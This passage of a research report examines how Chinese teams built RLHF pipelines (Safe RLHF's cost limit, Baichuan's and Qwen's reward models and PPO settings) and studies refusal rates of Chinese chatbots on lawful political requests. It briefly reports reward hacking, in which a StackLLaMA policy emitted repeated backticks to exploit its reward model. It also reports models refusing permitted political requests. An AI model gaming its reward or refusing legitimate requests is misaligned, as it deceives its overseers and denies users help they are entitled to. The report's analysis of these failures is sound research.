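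Because of that boundary, the group can state safety as a limit. Leaving aside the usual KL penalty, the policy has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice, PPO maximises $r - \lambda c$, and the system keeps adjusting $\lambda$. While the policy's average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once the policy is safe enough, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

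Suppose a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock. Full instructions have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a polite refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −2. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the instructions score 2 and the refusal 1.5, so training favours the instructions. If too many such instructions push the average cost over the limit and $\lambda$ rises to 1, the instructions score 1 and the refusal 2.5, so training favours the refusal.

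Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of this, collecting new labels each time and adding new red-teaming prompts from the second round on. On their evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Based on human evaluations, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. However, Alpaca was easy to improve because it had no particular safety training, and some of the test prompts came from the same red-teaming sessions as the training prompts.

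Dai and colleagues' comparisons of Safe RLHF with two simpler methods are more informative. For the first, annotators labeled the first round's answers again with one overall preference. They agreed with one another on 61.65% of these labels, compared with 69% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. PPO on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. For the second, the researchers kept the two scores separate but fixed the weight on cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one aim for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains than Safe RLHF's adjustable weight. GPT-4 judged the fixed-weight comparisons.

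A limit on the average cost can be met even when some answers are very harmful. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues had wanted every answer to be safe, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter condition. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several later attempts to improve on this, including HC-RLHF (2025), which replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and SafeDPO (2025), which doesn't use reinforcement learning.

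### Baichuan 2's reward model

Baichuan began with SFT on more than 100,000 examples. Its annotators labelled prompts by whether they concerned helpfulness or harmlessness, following principles that Yang and colleagues compare to those of Anthropic's Claude. A senior annotator checked a sample from each batch, and the company rejected batches that fell short.

For the reward model, Baichuan's team sorted prompts into 6 broad categories, 30 narrower ones and more than 200 narrower still, so that the training data would cover the full range of user requests. Baichuan 2 models of different sizes generated the answers, some after SFT only and some after PPO. Reward models become less accurate as the policy changes, a problem Fudan studied a few months later, and including answers from PPO models is a sensible way to deal with it.

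Yang and colleagues also tried adding answers from other companies' models and from open datasets, but these didn't make the reward model more accurate. MOSS's developers had relied almost entirely on such answers. The Baichuan team takes the result as a sign of consistency within the Baichuan 2 family. A simpler explanation is that a reward model learns most from answers like the ones it will score.

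The most useful result in this part of the report is the reward model's accuracy at each level of difference between two answers.

| Difference between the answers | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 54.5% |
| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Significantly better | 81.5% |

A reward model's accuracy means little without a description of the test pairs. Baichuan's model would score 69% on a test with equal numbers of pairs at each level, but about 80% on a test with only the top two levels. We therefore can't tell from Zhipu's 65% and the 96.6% of MOSS's preference model which team had the better reward model.

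The reward model's 54.5% accuracy on "unsure" pairs is not a serious flaw, since even the annotators could hardly choose between those answers. Its 81.5% accuracy on pairs where one answer was significantly better is more worrying. It scored the worse answer higher in nearly one in five of those pairs, and PPO can exploit such mistakes if they follow a pattern.

Baichuan seems to have made little use of these ratings in training. It used the same loss as InstructGPT, which gives a negligible difference as much weight as a significant one. Yang and colleagues don't mention trying margins like Llama 2's, although Baichuan's annotators had supplied the kind of ratings that Fudan later had to estimate by voting.

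### Baichuan 2's safety training

Baichuan recruited ten annotators with experience in internet security, who wrote the first safety prompts using six types of attack and more than 100 detailed safety categories. The team wrote responses by drawing on passages from its pre-training data, which gave it about 1,000 examples for an initial round of training. The ten experts then directed 50 outsourced annotators to attack the resulting model, which produced 200,000 attack prompts. The team generated answers to these prompts with different degrees of safety.

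In reinforcement learning for safety, the team first used DPO to fix particular weaknesses with a small amount of labelled data, then ran PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues mention neither a cost model nor an adjustable penalty, so Baichuan 2 apparently didn't use Safe RLHF, even though the two papers share authors.

According to Yang and colleagues, this training made the models much less harmful and left helpfulness largely unchanged. They support this with a chart of scores before and after the whole safety procedure, but don't explain who or what assigned the scores. The chart also doesn't show the effects of PPO and DPO separately.

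Baichuan built a test of 70,000 prompts in seven categories, modeled on BeaverTails, to compare its chatbot with others. Annotators wrote 1,400 prompts, a language model expanded the set, and people then cleaned it up. In six categories, the larger Baichuan 2 chat model scored within about one percentage point of Vicuna-13B, an American model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. In the seventh, "sensitive topics", which include international politics, Baichuan 2 scored 87.1% and Vicuna 61%. Baichuan wrote the prompts and decided what counted as a good answer, so its lead mostly shows that it had trained the model to meet its own standard.

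### Qwen's reward model

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes Alibaba's models, which had 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The team used RLHF because they thought SFT alone might limit a model's creativity and ability to generalise, and because SFT tended to overfit.

The Qwen team adopted Anthropic's preference-model pre-training on cheaper comparisons, then fine-tuned the reward model on its annotators' judgements of Qwen's answers. It chose prompts using about 6,600 tags and a sampling method that balanced variety and complexity. The tags are far more detailed than Baichuan's 200 or so categories, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because a prompt can carry several tags.

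The Qwen team generated answers with Qwen models of several sizes and varied the sampling settings, because varied answers were easier for annotators to tell apart and improved the reward model. Annotators scored each answer, and the team formed preference pairs from the scores. Easy pairs carry the same risk as in MOSS's preference data, but at least all of Qwen's answers came from one family of models.

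The next table gives the reward model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning on Qwen's comparisons.

| Test pairs | After preference-model pre-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from Qwen models without RLHF | 62.68% | 74.78% |
| Answers that include Qwen models with RLHF | 61.62% | 69.71% |
| Anthropic's early helpfulness data | 76.52% | 73.98% |
| Anthropic's online helpfulness data | 65.43% | 64.57% |
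| OpenAI's summarisation data | 69.60% | 69.99% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on answers from Qwen models without RLHF and by 8 on the set that included RLHF models. It barely raised accuracy on OpenAI's data and slightly lowered it on Anthropic's. Pre-training therefore gave Alibaba's reward model a reasonable start, but it couldn't replace labels for Qwen's own answers. The team interprets the first column as good generalisation to unfamiliar data, but that is hard to check because the researchers don't identify the comparisons used in pre-training, and some could have resembled the test sets.

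After fine-tuning, the reward model was 5 points less accurate when the test included answers from RLHF models. The drop was larger in Anthropic's data, at 9 points between its early comparisons and its online ones. This fits Fudan's later finding that reward models get worse at ranking answers as PPO changes the policy. But RLHF should also make answers better and more alike, which would make them harder for people to rank too, so accuracy alone can't separate the two causes.

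### The PPO settings

The table sets Fudan's July recommendations, PPO-max, and the related experiments beside the two companies' settings.

| Setting | Fudan | Baichuan 2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of policy | Mainly 7 billion | 7 and 13 billion | 14 billion in the human evaluation |
| Critic trained alone at first | Until its error approaches zero | 20 steps | 50 steps |
| KL weight | 0.05 in the test of the penalty | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | 0.04 |
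| PPO clipping range, $\epsilon$ | Several values gave similar results | 0.1 | Not given |
| Policy's learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Reward normalisation | Running mean and standard deviation, then clipping | Not mentioned | Based on the running mean |
| Clipped critic loss | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, at 0.15 |
| Pre-training term | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
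| Length of run | 10,000 steps in the stability test | 350 iterations | Not given |

The most unusual setting is Baichuan's KL weight, which starts at ten times OpenAI's value and ends at a quarter of it. Early in the run, when the policy has barely moved from the reference model, an answer with a log-ratio of 10 loses 2 points of reward. At the end, an answer with a log-ratio of 100 loses only 0.5 points. The penalty is therefore weakest when the policy is most likely to be writing answers that the reward model can't judge.

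Yang and colleagues don't explain this choice. A strong penalty at the start could protect the policy while the critic is still inaccurate, particularly since the critic had only 20 steps of training beforehand. If the weight fell by the same amount at each iteration, it stayed above Qwen's 0.04 for the first 287 of the 350 iterations. Stopping at 350 would then have limited the damage from the weak penalty at the end. Fudan tested only constant weights, so its experiments don't show whether Baichuan's schedule was better.

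Baichuan's learning rate was ten times Fudan's, which allows larger updates. Its clipping range was 0.1, half of the 0.2 that OpenAI had used, so PPO stopped rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond 10%. With the higher learning rate, updates were more likely to reach this limit than in Fudan's runs.

Qwen's settings are closer to Fudan's. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba froze the policy for 50 steps so that the critic could adapt to the reward model, and gave the critic a learning rate five times the policy's. The policy generated two answers at a time to each prompt, which the team found more effective in internal tests. They don't give a reason, but a second answer would help the critic learn how much of a score comes from the prompt and how much from the answer.

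During training, they also had the policy sample each token only from the most probable ones that together made up 90% of the probability. This slightly reduced the variety of its answers, but reward rose faster and ended higher. Higher reward is weak evidence of better answers, as Fudan's collapsed runs had shown, and the team doesn't report a human comparison of the two sampling methods.

The Qwen team added pre-training text to PPO to limit the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities during RLHF. The method worked only with much more of this text than PPO data. Too much weight on the text kept the policy from learning what the reward model scored highly, while too little did little to protect its other abilities. The team found that, with its reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics. OpenAI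 had found otherwise with its 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose benchmark scores still fell with a far stronger penalty. Alibaba published no scores for these experiments, so we can't tell whether the size of the model, the reward model or the choice of tests explains the difference.

### Did the companies follow Fudan?

The similarities don't show that either company followed Fudan. Yang and colleagues don't cite *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, and neither does the RLHF section of the Qwen report. Both teams cite the MOSS paper as an example of an open chatbot and its data, so they knew of other work from Fudan. For RLHF, they credit American research, above all InstructGPT.

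The KL penalty and the pre-training term are both in OpenAI's paper, an obvious common source. Training the critic first is the closest match to Fudan's own advice, but any team might think of it after seeing an untrained critic give poor estimates at the start of a run. The reports came out only two months after Fudan's study, so the companies may have chosen their settings before they could read it. The reports don't cite the study, but engineers might still have read it or used its code.

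### What the companies measured

To test what RLHF added to SFT, the Qwen team wrote 300 Chinese instructions covering knowledge, language understanding, creative writing, coding and mathematics. Three annotators ranked the answers of five models: the 7-billion-parameter Qwen after SFT, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen after SFT, the same 14-billion-parameter model after RLHF, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team reported how often each of the other four models beat, tied with or lost to GPT-3.5.

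The team reports that the RLHF model did clearly better than the SFT model of the same size and worse than GPT-4. But it shows the results only in a chart, gives no percentages in the text, and doesn't compare the SFT and RLHF models directly. With 300 instructions, two win rates near 50% would need to differ by about 8 percentage points to rule out chance, or somewhat less because every model answered the same instructions. The annotators also considered how informative each answer was, which could favour longer ones, and the team gives no average lengths.

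Baichuan reported how accurate its reward model was and which settings the team used, but it published no comparison of its chat models before and after PPO. Readers therefore can't tell whether PPO made Baichuan 2 more helpful than SFT had. Most of the benchmark results are for the base models, which had no RLHF.

Neither company reported how many comparisons its reward model was trained on or how often its annotators agreed. They also didn't publish tests that changed one PPO setting at a time and had people judge the results. Baichuan's falling KL weight and Qwen's paired answers may have helped, but another team would have to run those tests to find out.

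## What did the teams rely on besides the papers, and what did they give back?

Besides the American papers, the Chinese teams relied on open base models, general software for training large models and, from July 2023, Meta's detailed account of how it had trained Llama 2. Free RLHF code was available by spring 2023, but Fudan and Zhipu wrote their own, and Baichuan and Alibaba did not name the code they used. In return, Fudan released its PPO code, two reward models and, later, an annotated copy of Anthropic's preference data. Other researchers' use of this work is harder to trace.

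### Open RLHF code in early 2023

OpenAI had published working RLHF code in 2019, with an experiment that trained the small model GPT-2 to continue text in a requested style. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce the results. They thought the code was good for studying the engineering details, although it depended on an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. OpenAI released nothing comparable for InstructGPT. Jiqizhixin (2023) complained that the company had named PPO as its algorithm without disclosing the training details, and added that no Chinese team had yet published a complete study of how to keep PPO stable.

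By the end of April 2023, other developers had filled part of the gap.

| Software | Developer | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| trlX | CarperAI, an offshoot of the EleutherAI research collective | OpenAI's 2020 experiment on summarising Reddit posts, using the open model GPT-J |
| TRL, with its StackLLaMA example | Hugging Face | SFT, reward modelling and PPO on LLaMA-7B, with votes on Stack Exchange answers in place of hired labellers |
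| DeepSpeed-Chat | Microsoft | InstructGPT's three stages, using Meta's OPT models |
| ColossalChat | HPC-AI Tech, a start-up founded by a professor in Singapore | The same three stages on LLaMA, with about 100,000 questions and answers in Chinese and English for SFT |

These projects reproduced the procedure but not the quality of InstructGPT or ChatGPT. CarperAI came closest to a scientific replication, because it repeated a published experiment and could compare results. Microsoft mostly demonstrated speed, reporting that DeepSpeed-Chat could train a 13-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on one server with eight A100 processors. That made experiments cheaper but didn't guarantee a good assistant.

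StackLLaMA describes a failure much like Fudan's pattern collapse. In some runs the reward suddenly jumped because the policy's answers consisted mostly of repeated backticks, the marks that open a block of code on Stack Exchange. Answers with code tended to get more votes there, so the reward model had learned to favour the marks themselves. The developers considered the problem rare and expected the KL penalty to prevent it.

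*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* cites StackLLaMA as evidence that reinforcement learning on language models often fails. Yet its abstract describes an "absence of open-source implementations", which was no longer accurate by July 2023. It would have been fairer to say that nobody had released a complete set of code, models and preference data for a Chinese assistant, along with experiments on which settings mattered. The abstract of *Delve into PPO*, the workshop version that Zheng and colleagues presented later that year, omits the claim. They may have dropped it because it was out of date, or only because it came just before a sentence about their own code release.

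### Why Zhipu wrote its own software

Zhipu's team found the public code too slow. *ChatGLM-RLHF* says that trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat use fully sharded data parallelism, and criticises them for sending too much data between processors when training every parameter of a large model.

Full sharding saves memory by giving each processor only a slice of the model. Before a processor can compute a layer, it has to collect the rest of that layer from the others. A 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so on 64 processors each one stores 1 gigabyte and has to receive the other 63 for every pass through the model. SFT processes all the tokens of an answer in one pass, but generating an answer takes one pass per token. For a batch of answers 268 tokens long, the average in Zhipu's preference data, each processor would have to receive about 17 terabytes. Zhipu instead used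 tensor parallelism, in which each processor keeps its part of every layer and sends only the results of its calculations.

Microsoft's engineers knew about this problem and gave DeepSpeed-Chat a "hybrid engine" that can switch to tensor parallelism while the policy generates answers and back to sharding for the updates. Zhipu's description doesn't mention this feature, and the team published no speed comparison, so it isn't clear how much time its own software saved.

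The team describes its framework as built "from scratch", but it credits the parallel training methods to Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The installation instructions in Fudan's *MOSS-RLHF* repository list DeepSpeed and several Hugging Face libraries, but not TRL or trlX. DeepSpeed is a general training library, and DeepSpeed-Chat is a separate package that runs RLHF on top of it. Fudan therefore used American tools to handle large models and wrote the PPO part itself, though an installation list can't rule out that someone copied or adapted a few functions.

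### Open base models

Both Fudan projects built on other organizations' base models. MOSS started from Salesforce's CodeGen, and the PPO study started from Meta's LLaMA. Salesforce and Meta had already paid for most of the pre-training, which cost far more than a university laboratory could afford.

LLaMA was a poor starting point for a Chinese assistant, though. In tests by Yang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B answered 27.1% of C-Eval's four-option questions correctly, when guessing would score about 25%. Baichuan 2's base model of the same size scored 54%. Further training on Chinese data helped somewhat. LLaMA-13B scored 28.5%, and Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B, a Chinese adaptation of it, scored 38.8%. Fudan used a similar adaptation, OpenChineseLLaMA, because LLaMA was weak in Chinese.

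Llama 2's small vocabulary was another handicap. Its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has 32,000 entries, compared with Baichuan 2's 125,696. By Baichuan's measure of compression, the same text takes about twice as many tokens with Llama 2's vocabulary. The model has to run once for each token it generates, and generating answers already took up most of Zhipu's PPO training time.

Baichuan, Alibaba and Zhipu pre-trained their own base models. They had the money to do so, and LLaMA's licence didn't allow commercial use. The American contribution to these models was mostly published research on architecture and training rather than weights.

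### Llama 2 as a second account of RLHF

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, one week after Fudan's PPO study. Its paper gave Chinese teams a second detailed account of RLHF at a large company, in some respects more useful than OpenAI's. Meta described how it collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained five successive versions of the chat model, using new comparisons to keep the reward models accurate as the answers improved.

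The paper also showed that much of the improvement could come without PPO. For the first four versions, Meta used rejection sampling, with SFT on the answers that scored highest. Only the last version added PPO. A team that found PPO unstable could start with a much simpler method if it had a good reward model. But Meta kept its comparisons and reward models private, so other teams still had to collect their own labels.

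Baichuan 2 appeared less than two months after the Llama 2 paper and clearly draws on it. Yang and colleagues compare their reward model's behaviour with Llama 2's and follow Meta's version of a test for toxic language. They also use Meta's terms to rate the difference between two answers, but with five ratings instead of four, because Meta had combined the bottom two.

The PPO settings are weaker evidence of a connection. Yang and colleagues at Baichuan report much the same list of settings as Meta. Their KL weight ends at 0.005, Meta's value for its larger models, and their 350 iterations fall within Meta's range of 200 to 400. The other values differ, and any PPO run has settings of this kind. The Baichuan team could have used Meta's paper as a template and then tuned the numbers, but it doesn't credit Meta for any of them.

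Zhipu used Llama 2 mainly for comparison. *ChatGLM-RLHF* compares its reward model's accuracy with Meta's and discusses rejection sampling as an alternative to PPO. The team expected PPO to do better because it learns from the policy's latest answers, but they tested only PPO and DPO. Fudan's team borrowed Meta's idea of a margin between scores in its second study.

### Which sources did each team credit?

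The next table lists the sources each team named for its RLHF work. "None named" means the team named no sources in the part of its report that describes RLHF. The table leaves out MOSS because its final method was not RLHF, though it too drew on Anthropic's prompts and OpenAI's models.

| Component | Fudan's PPO study | Baichuan 2 | Qwen | ChatGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Anthropic, InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA | Principles "similar to" Claude's | InstructGPT, for helpfulness | InstructGPT and Anthropic |
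| Loss functions | OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation; Anthropic for the language-modelling term | InstructGPT | InstructGPT and earlier OpenAI work for the overall method; no formula | None named for the reward model; Stanford for DPO |
| Preference data | Anthropic's HH-RLHF and its own Chinese labels | Its own | Its own, plus pre-training comparisons with no source named | Its own |
| Base model | LLaMA and OpenChineseLLaMA | Its own | Its own | Its own |
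| RLHF code | Its own, using DeepSpeed and Hugging Face libraries | None named | None named | Its own, with methods from DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM |
| Stability settings | Studies of games and robots, OpenAI and Anthropic | None named | Internal tests for sampling two answers; otherwise none named | Its own reference score, with a similar idea noted at Berkeley |
| Annotation | Hired annotators; no source named for their guidelines | Its own prompt categories; principles as above | Its own guidelines; Lu and colleagues (2023) for choosing prompts | Its own guidelines |

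All four teams cite OpenAI's 2017 paper for PPO. They mostly cite American sources for their aims and loss functions, which they could copy from published papers. The companies mostly describe their own arrangements for annotation, since they needed people who could judge answers in Chinese. The "none named" entries are mainly for code and stability settings, where the American papers were least helpful.

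The credits are not always precise. Yang and colleagues at Baichuan cite a "Conversation with Claude AI assistant" for Claude's principles, which suggests that someone asked the chatbot. They don't reproduce the conversation or list the principles, so readers can't tell how closely the labelling rules followed Anthropic's own documents. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba credit preference-model pre-training to Anthropic's 2022 paper, although Askell and colleagues had proposed it in 2021.

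The Fudan paper also has simple citation errors. Beside its formula for the KL-penalised reward, it cites a study of how to sample words from a language model. Beside generalized advantage estimation, it cites a study of learning from dialogue, and its references omit the paper that introduced the method.

A team may have borrowed an idea even if it doesn't credit a source. Zhipu's supervised loss against forgetting closely resembles InstructGPT's extra term. The team cites InstructGPT elsewhere but presents its own loss as a new proposal and says that earlier studies had paid little attention to the problem. It is more careful to credit related work on the reference score, noting that Wu and colleagues at Berkeley had also replaced absolute feedback with relative feedback. Their paper appeared in October 2023, six months before Zhipu's, but Zhipu doesn't say whether it took the idea from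 them.

### What Fudan released

Fudan's first contribution was a working system, which was more complete in English than in Chinese. Between 12 and 14 July 2023, the team released its Chinese reward model, its English reward and SFT models, and the English policy after PPO, according to the *MOSS-RLHF* repository. Researchers working in English could therefore run PPO from the team's own starting point and compare the result with its finished policy. Those working in Chinese had to supply an SFT model because Fudan withheld its own.

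Meta's licence for LLaMA also prevented Fudan from posting full copies of its models. Instead, Fudan posted the difference between each trained parameter and the original, which users had to add to their own copy of LLaMA-7B. In its repository, Fudan thanked the Stanford group behind Alpaca for this technique and pointed users to a copy of LLaMA that a third party had posted.

The *MOSS-RLHF* team claims on its project page that the reward models work well across different models, but the PPO study includes no experiment that trains another team's policy against them. Baichuan and Alibaba both got their best results with comparisons of their own models' answers, so a borrowed reward model was probably more useful for learning the method than for building a finished product.

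In January 2024, the team added code for training reward models and a copy of HH-RLHF with an estimated preference strength for each pair. It also released a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned. These files let other researchers test the second study's methods without first training ten reward models. They work with any base model, and the repository's example starts from Llama 2.

### Who used the work outside China?

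Fudan's PPO study reached an international audience at NeurIPS 2023, where Zheng and colleagues presented *Delve into PPO* as a poster at the workshop on instruction tuning. According to the team's repository, the study won the workshop's best-paper award. The award means reviewers valued the work, but it doesn't show that they adopted PPO-max.

In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, for example, the Russian researchers Alexey Kutalev and Sergei Markoff tested PPO-max's way of normalising rewards and preferred to normalise advantages. This counts as use even though they rejected the advice, because they ran part of Fudan's method and reported the results.

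A passing citation is much weaker evidence. *ChatGLM-RLHF* lists Qwen and Peking University's Safe RLHF among earlier efforts to apply RLHF, but it doesn't describe anything Zhipu took from either. It cites Fudan's PPO study as an example of work on small models. Counting these citations as adoption would exaggerate the influence of all three, and the same caution applies to citations from abroad.

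A directory of open-source projects recorded 1,338 stars and 97 forks for *MOSS-RLHF* in March 2025. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, and neither count shows where the users were or whether they trained anything. The team had last updated the code in March 2024, so later users may have taken ideas from it while running newer software.

Zhipu's influence is even harder to trace. *ChatGLM-RLHF* doesn't announce a release of its comparisons, reward models or PPO code, so other teams could reuse only its ideas. Subtracting a reference answer's score takes a few lines of code, and an engineer could have learned the idea from Zhipu, from the Berkeley paper or from somewhere else, or worked it out alone.

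Much of the exchange would never appear in citations. Three of the PPO study's authors worked at ByteDance, which could have used the results in its own chatbots without publishing anything. Baichuan 2 had co-authors from Peking University, and a Baichuan employee later co-wrote a paper with the Fudan team. These shared projects show that people were in contact, but not what they taught one another. Engineers who changed jobs could also have taken knowledge of failed runs with them. The Fudan team stressed how much careful implementation matters in PPO, adding "practice makes perfect", and that kind of experience is hard to put into a paper or a repository.

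## Were these pipelines used to enforce political rules?

They may have been, but the public evidence can't confirm it. Chinese law required Zhipu, Baichuan and Alibaba to keep their public chatbots within political limits, and researchers have found that some of these companies' models refuse many requests about Chinese politics. But the companies have not published their preference labels, and a refusal can come from pre-training data, SFT or a separate filter rather than RLHF.

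### The rules for public chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it opens. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) adds that providers must prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models.

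McKay's *China Issues Rules for Generative AI, Mandating Adherence to 'Socialist Values'* reports that the government had not yet let any Chinese company open a ChatGPT-like service to the general public when it published the rules in July. ChatGLM and Baichuan's chatbot were in the first group approved, and both opened to the public at the end of August. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

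The rules leave companies a choice of methods. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a Chinese technical document for the safety assessments, covers the training text, the model and the safeguards around it. In 2025, regulators credited Baichuan with ending its use of questionable data sources and adopting strict standards for collecting web pages.

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures* exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Fudan's PPO study was a research project published a month before the rules took effect, so the Fudan team had less legal reason than the companies to train for political compliance.

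### Political content in the teams' papers

The Fudan team's *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* lists "political sensitivity" among the issues that its RLHF model handles better. But the sentence comes straight after the results for the English model, whose preference pairs came from Anthropic's mostly American crowdworkers. Those workers had no reason to apply Chinese rules. The paper doesn't define the phrase or list the topics in the 6,000 harmlessness pairs that trained the Chinese reward model.

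Zhipu's instructions to annotators leave more room for political judgements. According to *ChatGLM-RLHF*, annotators considered whether an answer contained harmful or toxic content, or content "that could potentially provoke controversy". In China, an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests could fail that test, but so could a tactless joke about a celebrity. The paper gives no examples of controversial content. Each label records only an overall choice, so even the labels wouldn't show why annotators rejected an answer.

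Baichuan's team gives the most detail about safety, and much of it concerns work done before RLHF. Yang and colleagues filtered violence, pornography, racial discrimination and hate speech out of the pre-training text. They also collected several million pages on subjects such as policy, law and traditional virtues from hundreds of websites they considered reputable, and increased how often these pages appeared in training. A model trained this way could lean towards official views before RLHF began.

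The team describes the categories in its safety test but doesn't list the safety categories behind its attack prompts. The test's "sensitive topics" category includes international politics, racial hatred, legal loopholes and relationships between humans and AI. One published example is "Do you support hegemonism?", which uses a common Chinese official term for domination by a powerful country. The team doesn't mention Chinese domestic politics in its description.

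Scores on this category don't look like a simple measure of compliance with Chinese rules. ChatGLM2-6B scored 61.8%, almost the same as Vicuna-13B, an American model that Baichuan's larger model had beaten easily. If the category mainly tested political limits that all Chinese companies enforced, ChatGLM2 should have done clearly better than Vicuna. However, Zhipu released ChatGLM2 in June 2023, before the rules took effect.

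Alibaba's report on Qwen lists violence, bias and pornography among the safety concerns covered in the model's SFT data. It doesn't include the full list or the instructions for labeling preferences, so the training data may or may not have covered political content.

### How often do the models refuse?

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations, and counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

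*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled design. It tested requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government between versions. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, also tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on the same prompts.

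| Study | Model | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Baichuan, 2023 | 145 questions in Chinese | 60.2% |
| Pan and Xu | ChatGLM, 2023 | The same questions | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.8 Max | 72 requests in English about activity in China | 70.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.8 Max | The same requests about a foreign country | 12.5% |
| *R1dacted* | QwQ-32B | 10,030 prompts on censored subjects | 0.13% (13 prompts) |

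The American models in Pan and Xu's study refused between 0 and 2.8% of the questions. According to the study's supplement, Baichuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues, and seldom on Chinese leaders and their policies, a pattern that general caution about politics would not produce.

CEIAS summarises the study as finding refusal rates of 30 to 60% in Chinese models, which leaves out ChatGLM's 10%. The ChatGLM version in the study dates from before the rules took effect, which could explain its low rate, but Pan and Xu point out that its university origins could too. One early model is not enough to show what the rules changed.

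Qwen3.8 Max's results are harder to attribute to general caution, because the requests about China and about a foreign country were otherwise identical. The model could also tell political organising from mere criticism when the researchers asked it to classify the requests. But the four American models in the study showed a smaller gap of the same kind, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign country, so such a gap doesn't prove that Chinese rules caused it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also reports that Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, though its refusal counts include some replies in which a model said it didn't know the person.

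QwQ's 13 refusals show that not every Qwen model blocks sensitive subjects outright, but not whether its other answers were frank. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that newer Qwen models refused less but slanted their answers more. The small Qwen3.5-4B refused nothing, yet its answers got the highest possible rating for slant. Counting only refusals also misses evasive answers. Liu and colleagues found that models from four Chinese companies sidestepped 23% of political requests in Chinese and only 2% in English.

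### Which stage produces a refusal?

A user sees only the final reply, and every stage of building a chatbot can affect it.

| Stage | How it could cause a refusal or a slanted answer | Evidence from these companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The text leaves out an event or gives mainly the official account | Baichuan's extra pages on policy and law |
| SFT | Example answers decline certain questions | Alibaba's examples on safety concerns, with no political list published |
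| RLHF | Annotators prefer answers that avoid a subject | Zhipu's guideline on controversy |
| Filter | Software blocks the request or the reply | An error code from Zhipu's own service |

The filter is the easiest stage to identify, but a block by the filter doesn't show what the model learned. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), researchers gave Zhipu's GLM 5 an annual report from the clothing company Ralph Lauren. Zhipu's service rejected the request with its content-filter code because the report mentioned business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The same study found that refusals depended on which service the researchers used to reach a model.

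ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* reports that Alibaba's and Baichuan's models gave different answers on Hugging Face and on platforms aimed at users in China. A filter or a different version of the model could explain this. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, since the models sometimes changed their stance when asked the same question again in the same language.

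Liu and colleagues counted blocks by Alibaba's filter as refusals, so Qwen3.8 Max's 70.8% may combine filter blocks with the model's own refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between a closed model and its filters "empirically opaque". Running downloaded weights avoids the company's filter but leaves three stages to separate.

Pan and Xu tried to isolate the effect of training data by asking the same questions in English. If gaps in Chinese training text caused the refusals, the models should refuse more often in Chinese. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Chinese and foreign models also differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions. Training data alone therefore probably doesn't explain the refusals, but this comparison can't separate the effects of RLHF,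 SFT and filters.

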